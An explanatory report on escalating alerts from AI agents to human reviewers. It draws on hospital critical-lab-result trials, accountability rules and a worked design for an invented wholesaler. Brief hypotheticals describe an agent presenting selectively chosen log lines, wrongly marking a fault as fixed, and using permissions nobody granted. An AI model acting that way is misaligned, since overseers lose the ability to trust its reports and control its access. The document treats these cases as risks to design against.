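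The overall figure of 6.8% therefore understates the failure rate for alerts containing information new to clinicians. People who run agents should also calculate failure rates separately for new and repeat alerts, because a team may deal promptly with the tenth warning about a familiar fault but neglect the first sign of an intruder.

### Three controlled studies of faster alerts

Three controlled studies on hospital wards tested whether doctors act sooner when alerts reach them directly or come with advice.

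Kuperman, Teich and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, described in *Improving Response to Critical Laboratory Results with Automation* (1999). Software checked laboratory results and medication records for 12 dangerous conditions and, when it found one, paged the doctor covering the patient. According to Liebow and colleagues, if nobody acknowledged the page within 15 minutes, the border of a computer screen on the ward turned red. After 30 minutes, a telephone operator called the ward. For patients in the control group, the laboratory phoned the nurses about critical results as usual.

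*Real-time clinical alerting* (Etchells, Adhikari and Cheung, 2010) compared paging the responsible doctor with phoning the ward at Sunnybrook in Toronto. The study randomised individual critical results, so one patient could have results in both groups.

Etchells, Adhikari and colleagues (2011), in *Real-time automated paging and decision support for critical laboratory abnormalities*, combined automated paging with treatment advice that doctors could look up on a smartphone or the hospital's intranet. This was a stepped-wedge study, in which units switch from the old system to the new one on different dates. The people who judged the outcomes didn't know whether the alerts had been on.

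| | Boston paging trial | Toronto paging trial | Paging with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 94 alerts with paging, 98 without | 165 critical results in total | 164 conditions with alerts, 334 without |
| Measure | Median time to appropriate treatment | Median time to a doctor's order | Median share of possible actions completed |
| With the new system | 60 minutes | 16 minutes | 50% |
| Without it | 96 minutes | 39.5 minutes | 50% |
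| p value | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

Only the Boston trial found a clear gain. The Toronto trial's larger apparent gain could be due to chance. Doctors responded to paged results in less than half the time, but a gap at least that large would turn up in about a third of such trials even if paging made no difference. The slowest responses were no faster with paging, either. A quarter of the paged results took longer than 141 minutes, compared with 104.5 minutes for the phoned results.

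The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of *Real-time clinical alerting* leaves all this out and reports that paging led to "more rapid corrective action". Liebow and colleagues quote the p value but still rate the reduction as substantial. A hospital that relied on the agency's summary could buy a paging system expecting to save 23 minutes per result, a saving the trial doesn't establish.

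None of the studies showed that patients came to less harm. Kuperman and colleagues found no significant difference in adverse events. In the study of paging with advice, patients got worse or had complications of treatment within 48 hours after 67 of 164 alerts (41%), compared with 112 of 334 conditions without alerts (34%). The difference was close to statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it is weak evidence that alerts do harm, because in a stepped-wedge study the alerts are on mostly in the later months, when the patients may have been sicker. *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes* followed patients on a blood thinner at a hospital that replaced manual alerts with text messages, and also found no significant difference in major bleeding.

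### Why the results differ

Doctors in Boston had more room to improve because, without paging, they took 96 minutes to order treatment, while those in Toronto took about 40 to write an order. Other large gains also came where delays had been long. Liebow and colleagues describe a hospital in Seoul where the median time to acknowledge a dangerously high potassium result fell from 213 minutes to 74.5 after the hospital began texting doctors, although the two measurements were four years apart.

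The comparison groups differed too. In Boston, paging helped most with alerts that fell outside the laboratory's criteria for a phone call, so nobody would have called about them without the software. For example, a slightly low potassium may be dangerous only because the patient takes digoxin, a heart drug. The Toronto trial covered only results that the laboratory already phoned to the ward. Liebow and colleagues' description suggests that staff made that call even when they also paged the doctor, in which case paging had little to add.

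All three studies were too small to settle the question of harm. If a third of patients had an adverse event without paging, as in the later study, and paging reduced that to a quarter, a trial would need about 460 alerts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The Boston trial had fewer than 100. Faster treatment may have prevented some harm that the trial was too small to detect.

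Doctors may also have had good reasons not to hurry. In *Not all critical laboratory values are equally urgent to physicians*, a letter about the Toronto trial, Tan, Lai and colleagues doubted that doctors treat every critical result alike. An average that combines potassium and haemoglobin results could hide a benefit for those where a delay of minutes matters.

Even with paging, a minority of the Boston patients must have waited many hours for treatment. The mean time to treatment was 4.1 hours with paging and 4.6 without, both far above the medians. Another page at the start would probably help those patients less than a check an hour or two later.

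### What happened after the calls at Siriraj Hospital

Doctors gain little from an alert about something they already know. Wongkrajang, Leelanuwatkul and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*, looked at what doctors did after staff at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok phoned through 1,870 critical results in January 2018. Within 30 minutes, doctors had treated the patient or ordered further tests in 328 cases (18%). In 1,406 cases (75%), they only monitored the patient. In the rest, the time wasn't recorded, the record wasn't available, or the patient had died or refused treatment.

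The glucose results show why a hospital can't conclude that most of the calls were useless. Of 193 patients whose critical glucose the laboratory reported, staff treated only three within 30 minutes of the call and another 78 later. They had treated 68 on the basis of a bedside test. The share of patients treated is 2% if a hospital counts only the first group and 77% if it counts all three.

Some of the alerts concerned treatment going to plan. About 40% of the patients with high magnesium had pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, which doctors treat with magnesium sulphate. The target level during treatment is 5 to 9 milligrams per decilitre, but the laboratory called about anything above 4.7. An agent monitor makes the same mistake if it raises an alert about 50,000 deleted records during a clean-up that the owner has approved. It needs access to the owner's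 plan, and should alert only when the deletions go beyond it.

The study by Wongkrajang and colleagues has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls changed what doctors did, despite its title. They suggest lowering the haemoglobin limit because their patients may tolerate low levels without immediate treatment. Over 80% of the calls about low haemoglobin led only to monitoring in the first half-hour. But a transfusion often takes longer than that to arrange, so this figure only weakly supports making fewer calls.

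### Measuring the outcome and not the click

When a user approves an agent's request, the agent acts immediately, so there is almost no gap between acknowledgement and action. The gap that Singh and Thomas found appears when an agent reports a problem that somebody else has to solve. It also appears when a user refuses an agent's proposed repair, because the fault remains.

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers finds that the nightly backup of the orders database has failed for nine days. It alerts the engineer on duty, who clicks "acknowledge" and goes back to another task. A dashboard of acknowledgement times would count this as a success. If managers judge the team by that dashboard, engineers will learn to click sooner, which does nothing to fix the backup.

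A better measure is the share of alerts that led to an appropriate action before the deadline. Somebody has to define "appropriate" in advance. When Samal and colleagues tested their pager for newborn intensive care, a specialist listed the acceptable orders for each abnormal result, including six for low sodium. The team then searched the charts for any of those orders. For the failed backup, the list might include repairing the backup job, moving the database to a service with its own backups, and recording that the company no longer needs the data.

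Doing nothing is sometimes the right response to an alert. Samal and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor who wrote no order may have had a good reason that the chart didn't show. An agent's alert should therefore let the owner choose "no action needed" and give a reason. Otherwise, the figures would not distinguish sound decisions from neglect.

The list should also distinguish fixing a problem from rechecking it. After the pager arrived, doctors responded to abnormal results no more often than before, but they ordered more repeat tests (26 after 378 results, compared with seven after 278). A repeat test can be sensible, but it doesn't correct a baby's abnormal sodium level. An engineer who tells an agent to "check again and report back" has also responded without fixing the problem, so the alert should stay open.

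Managers need to see the slow cases as well as typical ones. In the Toronto trial, the median improved but the slowest quarter didn't. A report that gives the number of alerts still unresolved at their deadline, with a line about each, is harder to misread than an average.

A high completion rate doesn't prove that the alerts caused the actions. In the study of paging with advice, doctors completed half of the possible actions when the alerts were off. Counting only the actions that followed alerts could have led the hospital to credit the alerts with all of them. A company can test this on minor findings by sending a random half as alerts and listing the other half on a dashboard. If engineers fix as many of the dashboard findings as the alerted ones within a week, minor findings don't need alerts.

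### The content of an escalation message

A person who opens an alert has to work out what happened, whether it matters and what to do. If the message leaves that work to them, they may put it off. An escalation message should therefore contain what the agent found, what is at stake, when the decision is due and what the choices are. For the failed backup, it might read:

> **For:** Priya Shah, duty engineer
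>
> **Found:** The orders database has had no successful backup since 2 May. Nine nightly backups have failed.
>
> **At stake:** The system will delete the 2 May copy at 18:00 on Friday. If the database then fails, the company will lose every order.
>
> **Decide by:** 16:00 on Friday.
>
> **Choices:** (1) Keep the 2 May copy for another 30 days, at a cost of about £40. (2) Let the system delete it. (3) Do something else. (4) Pass this to a colleague.
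>
> **If nobody answers:** The agent will keep the copy for seven more days and continue to alert people.

If the message said only "Backup anomaly detected, please review", Priya would have to open three other screens to learn the same facts. She might reasonably guess that one night's backup had failed and leave it until next week.

The message should state the deadline as a time and give the reason for it. If it is only marked "urgent", Priya knows how the sender ranks the problem, but not whether she can finish her current task first. Here the real limit is 18:00 on Friday, and the sender asks for an answer by 16:00 so that somebody still has time to step in.

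Each choice should include its main drawback, and the list should leave room for an answer the agent didn't think of. An agent that writes the choices can steer the decision, even unintentionally, by leaving out the best one. For common alerts, the company can write the choices in advance and let the agent fill in only the details.

The evidence on whether better content leads to more action is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt supplied the missing facts, but their exercise tested judgement and required everyone to answer. On hospital wards, adding advice to the alerts did not change how much doctors did. Doctors had to look up the advice separately and may not have done so. They may also have known what to do but lacked the time.

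If time is the obstacle, the message should make the action quicker. Samal and colleagues regretted that their unit still used paper orders, because a computer system could have let doctors order treatment directly from the alert. Agents can easily offer a similar shortcut. When Priya selects the first choice, the system can extend how long the 2 May copy is kept at once, without her opening the storage settings. A button like this suits small, reversible steps, but for anything destructive she should still have to check what the action will affect.

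Putting her name on the message may help too. One doctor who used the newborn unit's pager said it didn't carry the same responsibility as a call from the laboratory, where you give your name and know it will go into the patient's record. That is one person's opinion, but it fits the Houston finding that follow-up was late much less often when the message was spoken.

### Evidence from outside the agent

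Priya also needs a way to tell whether the message is true. The agent may have found no new backups only because somebody moved them to a folder it can't open. The hospital equivalent is an accurate report of a misleading reading from a haemolysed blood sample. If Priya sees only the agent's summary, she can't detect the mistake.

The system that sends the alert should therefore attach evidence it collects itself. In this case, a separate program with its own access to the storage could list the latest backup files with their dates and sizes. If the program finds a backup from last night, the message should show both accounts and flag the conflict. For a proposed deletion, the program could count the records the command would remove and show a few of them.

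A log isn't independent evidence if the agent can edit it or chooses which lines to show. An agent could quote nine genuine failure messages and omit a tenth line that records a successful backup to another server. The reviewer should be able to open the full log with one click, and the system should select the extract by a fixed rule, such as every backup event in the past two weeks.

Some findings have no number to check. If a customer-service agent asks to close an account because "the customer agreed", the best evidence is what the customer wrote. A reviewer who reads "I suppose I could cancel" might ask another question, but one who reads only the agent's summary would probably approve the closure.

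Collecting independent evidence takes some engineering, so a company should begin with the alerts where a wrong decision would do the most harm. When the evidence is unavailable, the message should include a note that it is unavailable, because a blank space could look as if the check had found nothing wrong.

### Later checks that the action happened

Hospitals have tested software that looks for missing follow-up instead of unopened alerts. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a trial in which a program searched patient records for four warning signs of cancer, including blood in the stool and a raised PSA, that nobody had followed up in time. Researchers read each flagged record to confirm the delay and contacted the clinician only if necessary. Patients whose clinicians got these messages were evaluated faster for prostate and colon cancer. The messages weren't fail-safe, and the researchers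 suggested case coordinators might be needed as a further back-up.

The program looked for positive tests with no follow-up, whether or not anyone had clicked on the original result. In the study by Singh and Thomas, this kind of check could in principle have found all 79 late cases, whereas a list of unopened alerts would have contained 12.

An agent system can set up such a check when it sends the alert. The check should inspect the storage itself rather than rely on Priya's answer, because she may choose to keep the old copy and the storage system may reject the change, or she may repair the backup job and it may fail again that night. The check should also run separately from the agent, since an agent that mistakenly marks a problem as fixed will probably repeat the mistake when it checks its own work.

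Whether somebody acted is a separate question from whether the action worked. Kuperman and colleagues measured both, recording when the doctor ordered treatment and when a later test showed that the danger had passed. Patients in the paging group recovered somewhat sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance. The backup's check has four likely results.

| What the check finds | What the system does |
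|---|---|
| The old copy is safe and a new backup restores correctly | Closes the alert |
| The old copy is safe but backups still fail | Keeps the alert open and checks again after the next backup |
| Nothing has changed | Reopens the alert and tells Priya what she chose and what is still wrong |
| Priya has recorded a reason for doing nothing | Closes the alert until a review date that she sets |

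A reopened alert should look different from the first one. If the system sends the same text again, Priya may assume it is a duplicate of an alert she has already handled. If the new alert reads "You chose to keep the 2 May copy on Tuesday, but the system is still due to delete it at 18:00 today", she can see why it has come back. If she doesn't respond, the alert moves up the escalation ladder.

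The check must also come early enough for a second attempt. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* found five cases in which a tracking system eventually caught a missed result, but only after the delay had happened. In one, a nurse going through a registry noticed a positive stool test and told the clinician to order a colonoscopy. For the backup, a check at 16:00 on Friday leaves two hours to find somebody else, while a check on Saturday morning would be too late to prevent the loss.

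Tracking systems can also fail. In the same VA investigations, nobody had entered one patient's melanoma into the biopsy tracking system, and the software that recalled patients for colonoscopies had malfunctioned. Manual entry is a weak point because the person who forgets to act may also forget to record that action is due. An agent system should create the follow-up check automatically with every alert. A company can test this by planting a harmless fault, marking the alert as resolved without fixing it, and seeing whether the alert reopens.

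## Who answers when an alert goes unread

*No News May Not Be Good News* (Moore, 2012) describes a ten-year-old girl who had lost 15 pounds in three months. Her paediatrician ordered blood tests on a Thursday. On Saturday the laboratory faxed the clinic an urgent result, a glucose of 320 mg/dL, more than twice the top of the normal range. The doctor covering the weekend never saw the fax. The girl's mother rang for the results on Monday morning, and the paediatrician found them near the end of the day. By then her glucose had reached 450 and she had early signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. She recovered with insulin and had no lasting harm.

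Several people could have prevented the delay, but laboratory rules cover only what the laboratory does. The laboratory could have telephoned, the covering doctor could have checked for faxes, the paediatrician could have looked up the tests he had ordered, and the clinic could have kept a list of pending results.

### Where the laboratory's duty ends

Under US federal regulations, as currently published in the eCFR, the government's online edition, a laboratory "must immediately alert the individual or entity requesting the test" when a result suggests an imminent threat to life or reaches a panic or alert value. It must also alert anyone else responsible for using the result. Under federal guidance for inspectors, the laboratory's records should show the date, the time, the result and whom staff told.

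The regulation doesn't define "immediately", set thresholds or mention read-back. It also allows the laboratory to alert an "entity", such as a clinic, so a laboratory could argue that Saturday's fax was enough. The better reading is that the laboratory hasn't alerted anyone if nobody has read the fax.

The *National Performance Goals* (2025) of the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, leave each hospital to fill these gaps. Since January 2026, the goals have required written procedures that define a critical result, specify who reports it and to whom, and set an acceptable time for reporting it. The hospital must also check whether staff meet that time. The matching rule for laboratories, in the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025), aims to reach the "responsible licensed caregiver", a description that doesn't cover a ward clerk, in time for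 prompt treatment.

ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, covers failed alerts in more detail. According to *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023) by NATA, an Australian accreditation body, staff must record the date and time, who was responsible, whom they notified, what result they gave and how they checked that the recipient had it right. They must also record "any difficulties encountered in notification", and the laboratory needs an escalation procedure for when staff can't reach a responsible person.

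Under these provisions, the laboratory's duty ends with a documented handover to someone who can act, and it doesn't have to check that anybody treated the patient. This limit is reasonable because laboratory staff can't examine patients or prescribe drugs. But laboratories disagree about what counts as a handover. Some leave a phone number with a clinic's answering service, without giving the result, and then regard the clinic as responsible. The operator can't treat anybody, so the patient's safety still depends on the operator finding a doctor.

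Under the federal rules for complex tests, a laboratory director who delegates duties "remains responsible for ensuring that all duties are properly performed". The rules also limit each director to five laboratories.

### What falls to clinicians and hospitals

After the handover, the clinician has to interpret the result and act on it, under the ordinary duty of care that malpractice law enforces. The hospital has to make that possible, for example by arranging cover for absent staff. In practice, people often don't know who is responsible. *Understanding missed opportunities for more timely diagnosis of cancer in symptomatic patients* lists uncertainty over who is "in charge" of a patient among the reasons that abnormal results go unrecognised. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* describes a 2017 review by Kwan and Singh of who should start follow-up after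 a scan. They concluded that the problem needed a mix of policy, software and help from patients, possibly including laws on health services' duty to notify.

Estimates of how often follow-up fails vary widely. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* gives a range of 1% to 22.9% of hospital admissions. It also cites a review by Callen and colleagues, where the failure rate ranged from 6.8% of abnormal-result alerts, in a study by Singh and Thomas, to 62% of abnormal glucose screening tests. Moore cites a primary care practice where patients with a dangerously high potassium of 6.0 or more waited a median of three days for any follow-up.

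The rates vary partly because researchers count different things as follow-up and partly because they study different patients. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* reviewed 17 studies, in which between 7.2% and 33% of abnormal mammograms had no follow-up within three months and between 27.3% and 71.6% had none at six months. Within one group of patients, the share without follow-up can only fall over time, so the higher range at six months must come from different studies. Because the rates vary this much between studies, a hospital has to measure its own failure rate to know it.

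Moore attributes 25% of malpractice lawsuits over missed or late diagnoses to avoidable failures in test follow-up systems. AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Alert* (2013), from a patient safety organisation linked to Harvard's malpractice insurer, puts the share at 30% for care in doctors' offices. *Can patients contribute to enhancing the safety and effectiveness of test‐result follow‐up?* cites Baylis and colleagues' study of 50 negligence claims against general practices in the UK and Ireland, which found that the harm was avoidable in most. The researchers chose claims involving the handling of test results, so the study can't show how common such claims are. None of these figures shows how courts or insurers divided the cost between doctors, clinics and laboratories.

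### Blaming the last click or the system

Suppose a doctor opens their 63rd alert of the day, which reports a dangerous potassium result. The doctor closes it to deal with another patient and forgets it, and the patient with the dangerous result dies.

The argument for blaming the doctor is that someone has to be responsible for the last step, and the doctor had both the authority to treat the patient and the last chance to do so. If a heavy workload always excuses a missed alert, doctors have little reason to read the next one carefully. The Houston study supports this argument, since some clinicians there didn't follow up a scan result because they thought it was someone else's job. A doctor who can't keep up can also warn the hospital, which may have no other way of knowing.

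Moore argues that missed results are a fault of the system and that "simply asking clinicians to work harder" can't fix it. He cites a study in which doctors reviewed more than 1,000 test results a week and spent over 70 minutes of each clinical day on them. At that volume, a doctor who handles 99.9% of results correctly still makes about one mistake a week. A doctor who made half as many mistakes would still make about one every two weeks.

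AMC PSO describes better evidence for this view, a study by Casalino and colleagues of almost 5,500 patients' records. Practices with better processes for managing results were less likely to fail to inform patients. Practices that mixed paper and electronic records did worse than those that used only one kind. Well-run practices may also hire more careful doctors, so the processes may not explain the whole difference.

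Blaming only the reader also encourages senders to send too much. If a hospital punishes a department for failing to send an alert but never for sending unnecessary ones, the department's safest policy is to send everything. Each extra alert then shifts more responsibility to the reader, who has less time for each one.

The Joint Commission tries to combine the two views. Hospitals must let staff report failures without fear of retaliation, since people who expect punishment are reluctant to report errors. But the rule still allows "holding individuals accountable for errors due to negligence". One way to tell negligence from a bad system is to ask what other competent people would have done with the same alert and workload. About 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so disciplining one of them would achieve little. If 19 out of 20 reviewers refuse a request and the other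 approves it without opening the evidence, that reviewer is more likely to have been negligent.

US law already limits how many microscope slides cytology staff may screen for signs of cancer, and makes the laboratory responsible for enforcing the limit. Like someone reviewing an agent's prompts, these screeners see mostly harmless cases and must not miss the rare dangerous one. Each may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes per slide. Under the regulation, this maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener, based partly on a recheck of 10% of the cases the screener judged negative, and reassesses it at least every six months.

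A company could copy this method for people who review agents, though 100 may be the wrong number. It could recheck a tenth of each reviewer's approvals and set a daily limit at the point where accuracy starts to drop. If the company then sent another hundred prompts to someone with a limit of 80, it would have to answer for what that person missed.

### Dividing the duty for agents

An agent involves more parties than a blood test. The Singapore Consensus, an international report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that no single party can ensure that agents are reliable and secure. That seems right, but shared responsibility could leave each party expecting another to act. The simplest remedy is to hold each party responsible for what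 it controls.

| Party | What it should answer for | Closest hospital counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Prompts that can show what an action will do, a reliable way to pause, and accurate figures for how often built-in checks fail | Maker of the laboratory's equipment and software |
| Organisation that deploys it | The alert list, the number of prompts per reviewer, training and cover | Hospital and laboratory director |
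| Person who sets the task | Clear instructions, and no more access than the task needs | Doctor who orders the test |
| Reviewer | Reading the evidence, deciding within their authority, and passing on what they can't judge | Clinician who takes the call |

The agent is not in the table because it can't pay damages or lose a licence. One person may hold several of these roles. For example, a freelance programmer who runs a coding agent is the deployer, task-setter and reviewer.

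Suppose a marketing assistant at a hotel chain asks an agent to email a newsletter to 8,000 past guests. The agent attaches a spreadsheet of guests' home addresses by mistake, and a reviewer approves the email. If the approval prompt displayed the spreadsheet and the reviewer had seen only ten prompts that day, the reviewer should take much of the blame. If the prompt showed only "Send newsletter?", most of the blame belongs to whoever designed it. If it was the reviewer's 190th prompt of the day, the hotel chain should answer for the workload. The marketing assistant may also share the blame for giving the agent access to a folder of addresses it didn't need.

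The hotel chain is still partly responsible if it buys the agent from another company. ISO (2022) makes a laboratory "ultimately responsible" for its information systems, and if an outside firm manages them, the laboratory must ensure that the firm meets the standard. This principle matters more as software takes over approvals, because there may be no human reviewer to hold responsible. Under ISO 15189, a laboratory that lets software release results must first validate and approve the criteria, and must be able to suspend the software quickly. A company that switches on an automated check for its agents should likewise have a named person approve that decision. The developer is still responsible for how well the check works and for warning customers when it changes, because customers can't inspect it themselves.

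The EU's AI Act also divides the duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agent that tidies a company's code would usually not be covered by these rules. The Act takes effect in stages, so a company whose agents are covered needs to check which duties already apply.

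Mitchell and colleagues object that, in practice, almost the entire burden falls on users. Companies tell users to review and audit an agent's work but give them almost none of the tools to do so. Governance frameworks describe what an overseer should be able to do, but rarely address whether a person could realistically do it at every decision. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important moments and help users catch up on what an agent has been doing, and they want deployers to train staff to recognise their own fatigue.

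It is reasonable to hold users responsible for their instructions and for the permissions they grant, because only they know what they wanted and many switch off the protections they have. But developers are still responsible for a prompt that hides what a command will do, because users can't redesign the prompt.

### A flag that OpenAI did not pass to the police

People can also read an alert and decide not to pass it on. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities about the ChatGPT conversations of the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge that February (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

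Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) summarises the Guardian's reporting on the case. In June 2025, OpenAI first flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence but did not alert the police. About eight months later, the shooter killed an educational assistant and five pupils at a school. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the lawsuit alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them.

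If the allegation is true, the alert reached people with the authority to act, and they decided not to. Faster delivery or more levels of escalation would have made no difference. In such a case, it matters who may decide, what threshold they apply, and whether anyone can challenge the decision.

The threshold for reporting a user to the police is harder to set than the one for reporting a potassium result. A laboratory reports to a doctor who ordered the test and wants to help the patient. A police report exposes a user who didn't request it, and most people who write about violence never hurt anyone. Suppose a company flags 20,000 such conversations a year, each from a different user, and ten of those users go on to attack somebody. If the company reported them all, 1,999 of every 2,000 names it gave the police would belong to people who did not go on to attack anyone.

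Human review can make reporting much more practical. If staff recommend contacting the police about 50 of those users, and five are among the ten future attackers, one report in ten is right. Many people would accept nine needless inquiries for a chance to prevent an attack, although each could frighten the user. British Columbia wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, which would take part of this choice away from the company.

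A company that may face such a choice should write down its threshold in advance and name the person who applies it. Anyone who overrules a recommendation to escalate should record the reason at the time, which will protect them if the reason was good.

### The record of an escalation

Poor records make it hard to establish whether a patient was told about a result. Casalino and colleagues found that, for 7.1% of abnormal results, doctors either hadn't told the patient or hadn't recorded doing so, so it's unclear from that figure how many patients went uninformed. AMC PSO warns that a doctor's defence against a malpractice claim can depend on evidence that the patient was properly notified. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* also found cases in the VA investigations where staff hadn't properly documented attempts to notify patients.

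For the hotel chain's newsletter, a useful record might contain the following.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who received the alert | Tom Reed, duty reviewer |
| When | Sent at 16:42:10, opened at 16:47:03, answered at 16:47:07 |
| What he saw | A saved copy of the prompt, which read "Send newsletter to 8,000 guests?" and did not show the attachment |
| What he decided | Approved, with no comment |
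| Who set the threshold | The head of marketing, on 3 March: ask before emailing more than 500 people |
| His workload | 190th prompt of the day, against a limit of 80 |
| What the agent then did | Sent 8,000 emails with the address spreadsheet attached |

The saved prompt shows that Tom couldn't have seen the spreadsheet even if he had looked for longer than four seconds, and the workload entry shows that the company had sent him more than twice his limit. An investigator who found only "approved by Tom Reed" in the log would probably have blamed him alone.

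The record should preserve the prompt exactly as it appeared. If the company stores only the details of the action and rebuilds the screen later, a redesigned prompt could show an attachment Tom never saw.

It is easy to leave out the name of whoever set the threshold, because that person is rarely present when something goes wrong. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to specify who may set or change the limits for alarms on patient monitors and similar equipment, and who may switch those alarms off. A company should record the same for its agents' alert list. If somebody had raised the email threshold from 500 to 10,000 people, the newsletter would have gone out without a prompt, and only the history of the alert list would show why.

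The log should also include alerts that failed to arrive and decisions not to escalate. ISO requires laboratories to make records as they do the work and, when somebody amends a record, to keep the original version and note who changed it and when. A company should keep its agents' log where the agents can't edit it.

Managers can make reviewers worse by misusing detailed records. If the hotel chain disciplined people for quick approvals, reviewers would soon learn to leave each prompt open for 30 seconds before clicking. The chain would do better to use the timings to improve prompts and set workloads, and to examine an individual's record only after an incident or when their decisions differ sharply from their colleagues' on similar prompts.

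## A worked escalation design for one agent deployment

This example uses an invented wholesaler, Harrow Foods, and invented figures. The company's AI agents take 20,000 actions a day. About 450 of these place orders or prepare payments, 1,600 change records or send messages, and the rest only read or compare information.

The company has no alert history to plan from, so it bases its estimate on a hospital's rate. Dighe and colleagues found that roughly 0.25% of results at Massachusetts General Hospital were critical. If the company escalates 0.25% of actions, people will receive 50 alerts a day, which will take 200 minutes to review at four minutes each.

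This rate is useful for a first staffing plan, but it depended on one hospital's patients and thresholds. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Critical Result Notification Protocol of Biochemistry Laboratory* (Thota and Bitla, 2023) compared studies in which between 0.08% and 0.96% of results were critical. At Harrow, that range would mean 16 to 192 alerts a day. Harrow also shouldn't treat 50 as a target, because staff might then add needless alerts in a quiet week and drop real ones during a wave of fraud.

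### The alert list

| Trigger | Tier and deadline | Recipient | Default while waiting | Reason | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment above £10,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past 30 days | Orange: accept within 30 minutes, decide by 15:00 | Duty payments manager | Hold this payment and make the others | Fraudsters pose as suppliers, and the money is hard to recover | 6 |
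| Order that takes the week's total with one supplier above £25,000 | Orange: decide by the end of the next working day | Manager of that budget | Don't place the order | Company policy requires approval, and a weekly total prevents order-splitting | 12 |
| Invoice for the same amount as another from that supplier in the past 60 days | Orange: decide by the end of the shift | Duty accounts clerk | Hold the invoice | The company may be paying twice | 20 |
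| Invoice more than 10% and more than £200 above the order | Yellow: weekly review | Buyer who placed the order | Hold the invoice, which is due in 30 days | The price or quantity may be wrong | 12 |
| Payment already sent to an account that is not in the supplier records | Red: accept within 5 minutes, act within 30 | On-call treasury manager | Stop further payments to that account | The bank may still be able to recall the money | Very few |
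| Agent uses a password or permission that nobody gave it | Red: accept within 5 minutes, act within 30 | On-call security engineer | Suspend that agent's access | Cases are rare enough to check every one | Very few |

Ordinary software checks all six triggers, so none depends on an agent's opinion of its own work. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such opinions. An agent that investigated 60 cases reached the right verdict in 39, while a simple cutoff on a fraud score was right in 43. The researchers then tried escalating a case if the agent asked for help or contradicted a clear-cut score. This rule sent two cases to a person, both of them agent errors, but would have missed the other 19 errors.

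Fixed rules also fail if their data is wrong. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) reports a simulated purchasing task in which checks before each action prevented every violation of a hard limit, provided the checks made no errors. If someone adds a fraudulent account to Harrow's supplier records, a payment to it won't trigger the fifth entry. The first entry is meant to catch the change to the records.

Besanson also recommends comparing the expected wait for a reviewer with how long an action stays reversible. If the wait is longer, the company should add staff, block the action or refuse it by default. Suppose Harrow's bank can usually recall a payment up to an hour after it is sent, but reaching a treasury manager at night takes 90 minutes. Harrow should then stop its agents from sending payments at night.

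If the company gives its agents a new tool, they can't use it until somebody has classified its actions.

### One alert from trigger to closure

At 10:05 on a Wednesday, an agent prepares to pay a £48,200 invoice from Delmore Packaging, another invented company. The software finds that Delmore's bank details changed on Monday, so it holds the payment and starts the escalation timer. The agent carries on with the day's other payments.

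The rota lists Ana Costa as duty payments manager. Her alert shows the amount, the old and new accounts, and the bank's 16:00 cutoff. It also lists the facts she needs to establish, with any available evidence for each, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. The delivery note shows that the goods arrived, and the purchase order confirms the price. The only evidence that Delmore asked for the change is an email, which anyone could have forged. The alert therefore includes a request to phone Delmore and the number from its original contract, because a number in the email could belong to a fraudster.

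Ana is in a meeting with her phone silenced. At 10:20 the alert goes to her deputy, Ben Osei, by ordinary phone call in case the messaging app has failed. He accepts it at 10:23, and Ana's copy then shows that he owns it.

Ben phones Delmore's accounts office, which tells him that Delmore has not changed banks. He restores the old bank details, approves payment to that account and reports the suspected fraud. He also checks for changes to any other supplier's details since Monday and finds none.

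At 15:30 a separate program checks the payments waiting to go to the bank and finds the £48,200 still addressed to the fraudulent account. The agent had copied that account number into the payment at 10:05, before Ben restored the old one. The alert reopens with this explanation. Ben corrects the payment, the program checks it again at 15:41, and the alert closes 19 minutes before the cutoff.

The log also records that Ana didn't answer. One missed alert means little, but if she misses most of those sent on Wednesday mornings, Harrow should change the rota or move her meeting.

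### Computing the measures

Suppose the four orange and yellow entries produce 3,250 alerts in the first quarter, which has 65 working days.

| Entry | Alerts | Action stopped or corrected | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details | 390 | 39 | 10% |
| Large orders | 780 | 117 | 15% |
| Possible duplicate invoices | 1,300 | 26 | 2% |
| Invoices above the order | 780 | 78 | 10% |
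| Total | 3,250 | 260 | 8% |

Harrow first estimates each entry's **positive predictive value** by dividing the number of actions that reviewers stopped or corrected by the number of alerts. Thota and Bitla measured something similar by reading the records of 100 randomly chosen patients for whom the laboratory had reported a critical result. In 91 cases, staff had started or changed treatment. Seven of the other nine were kidney patients already on dialysis.

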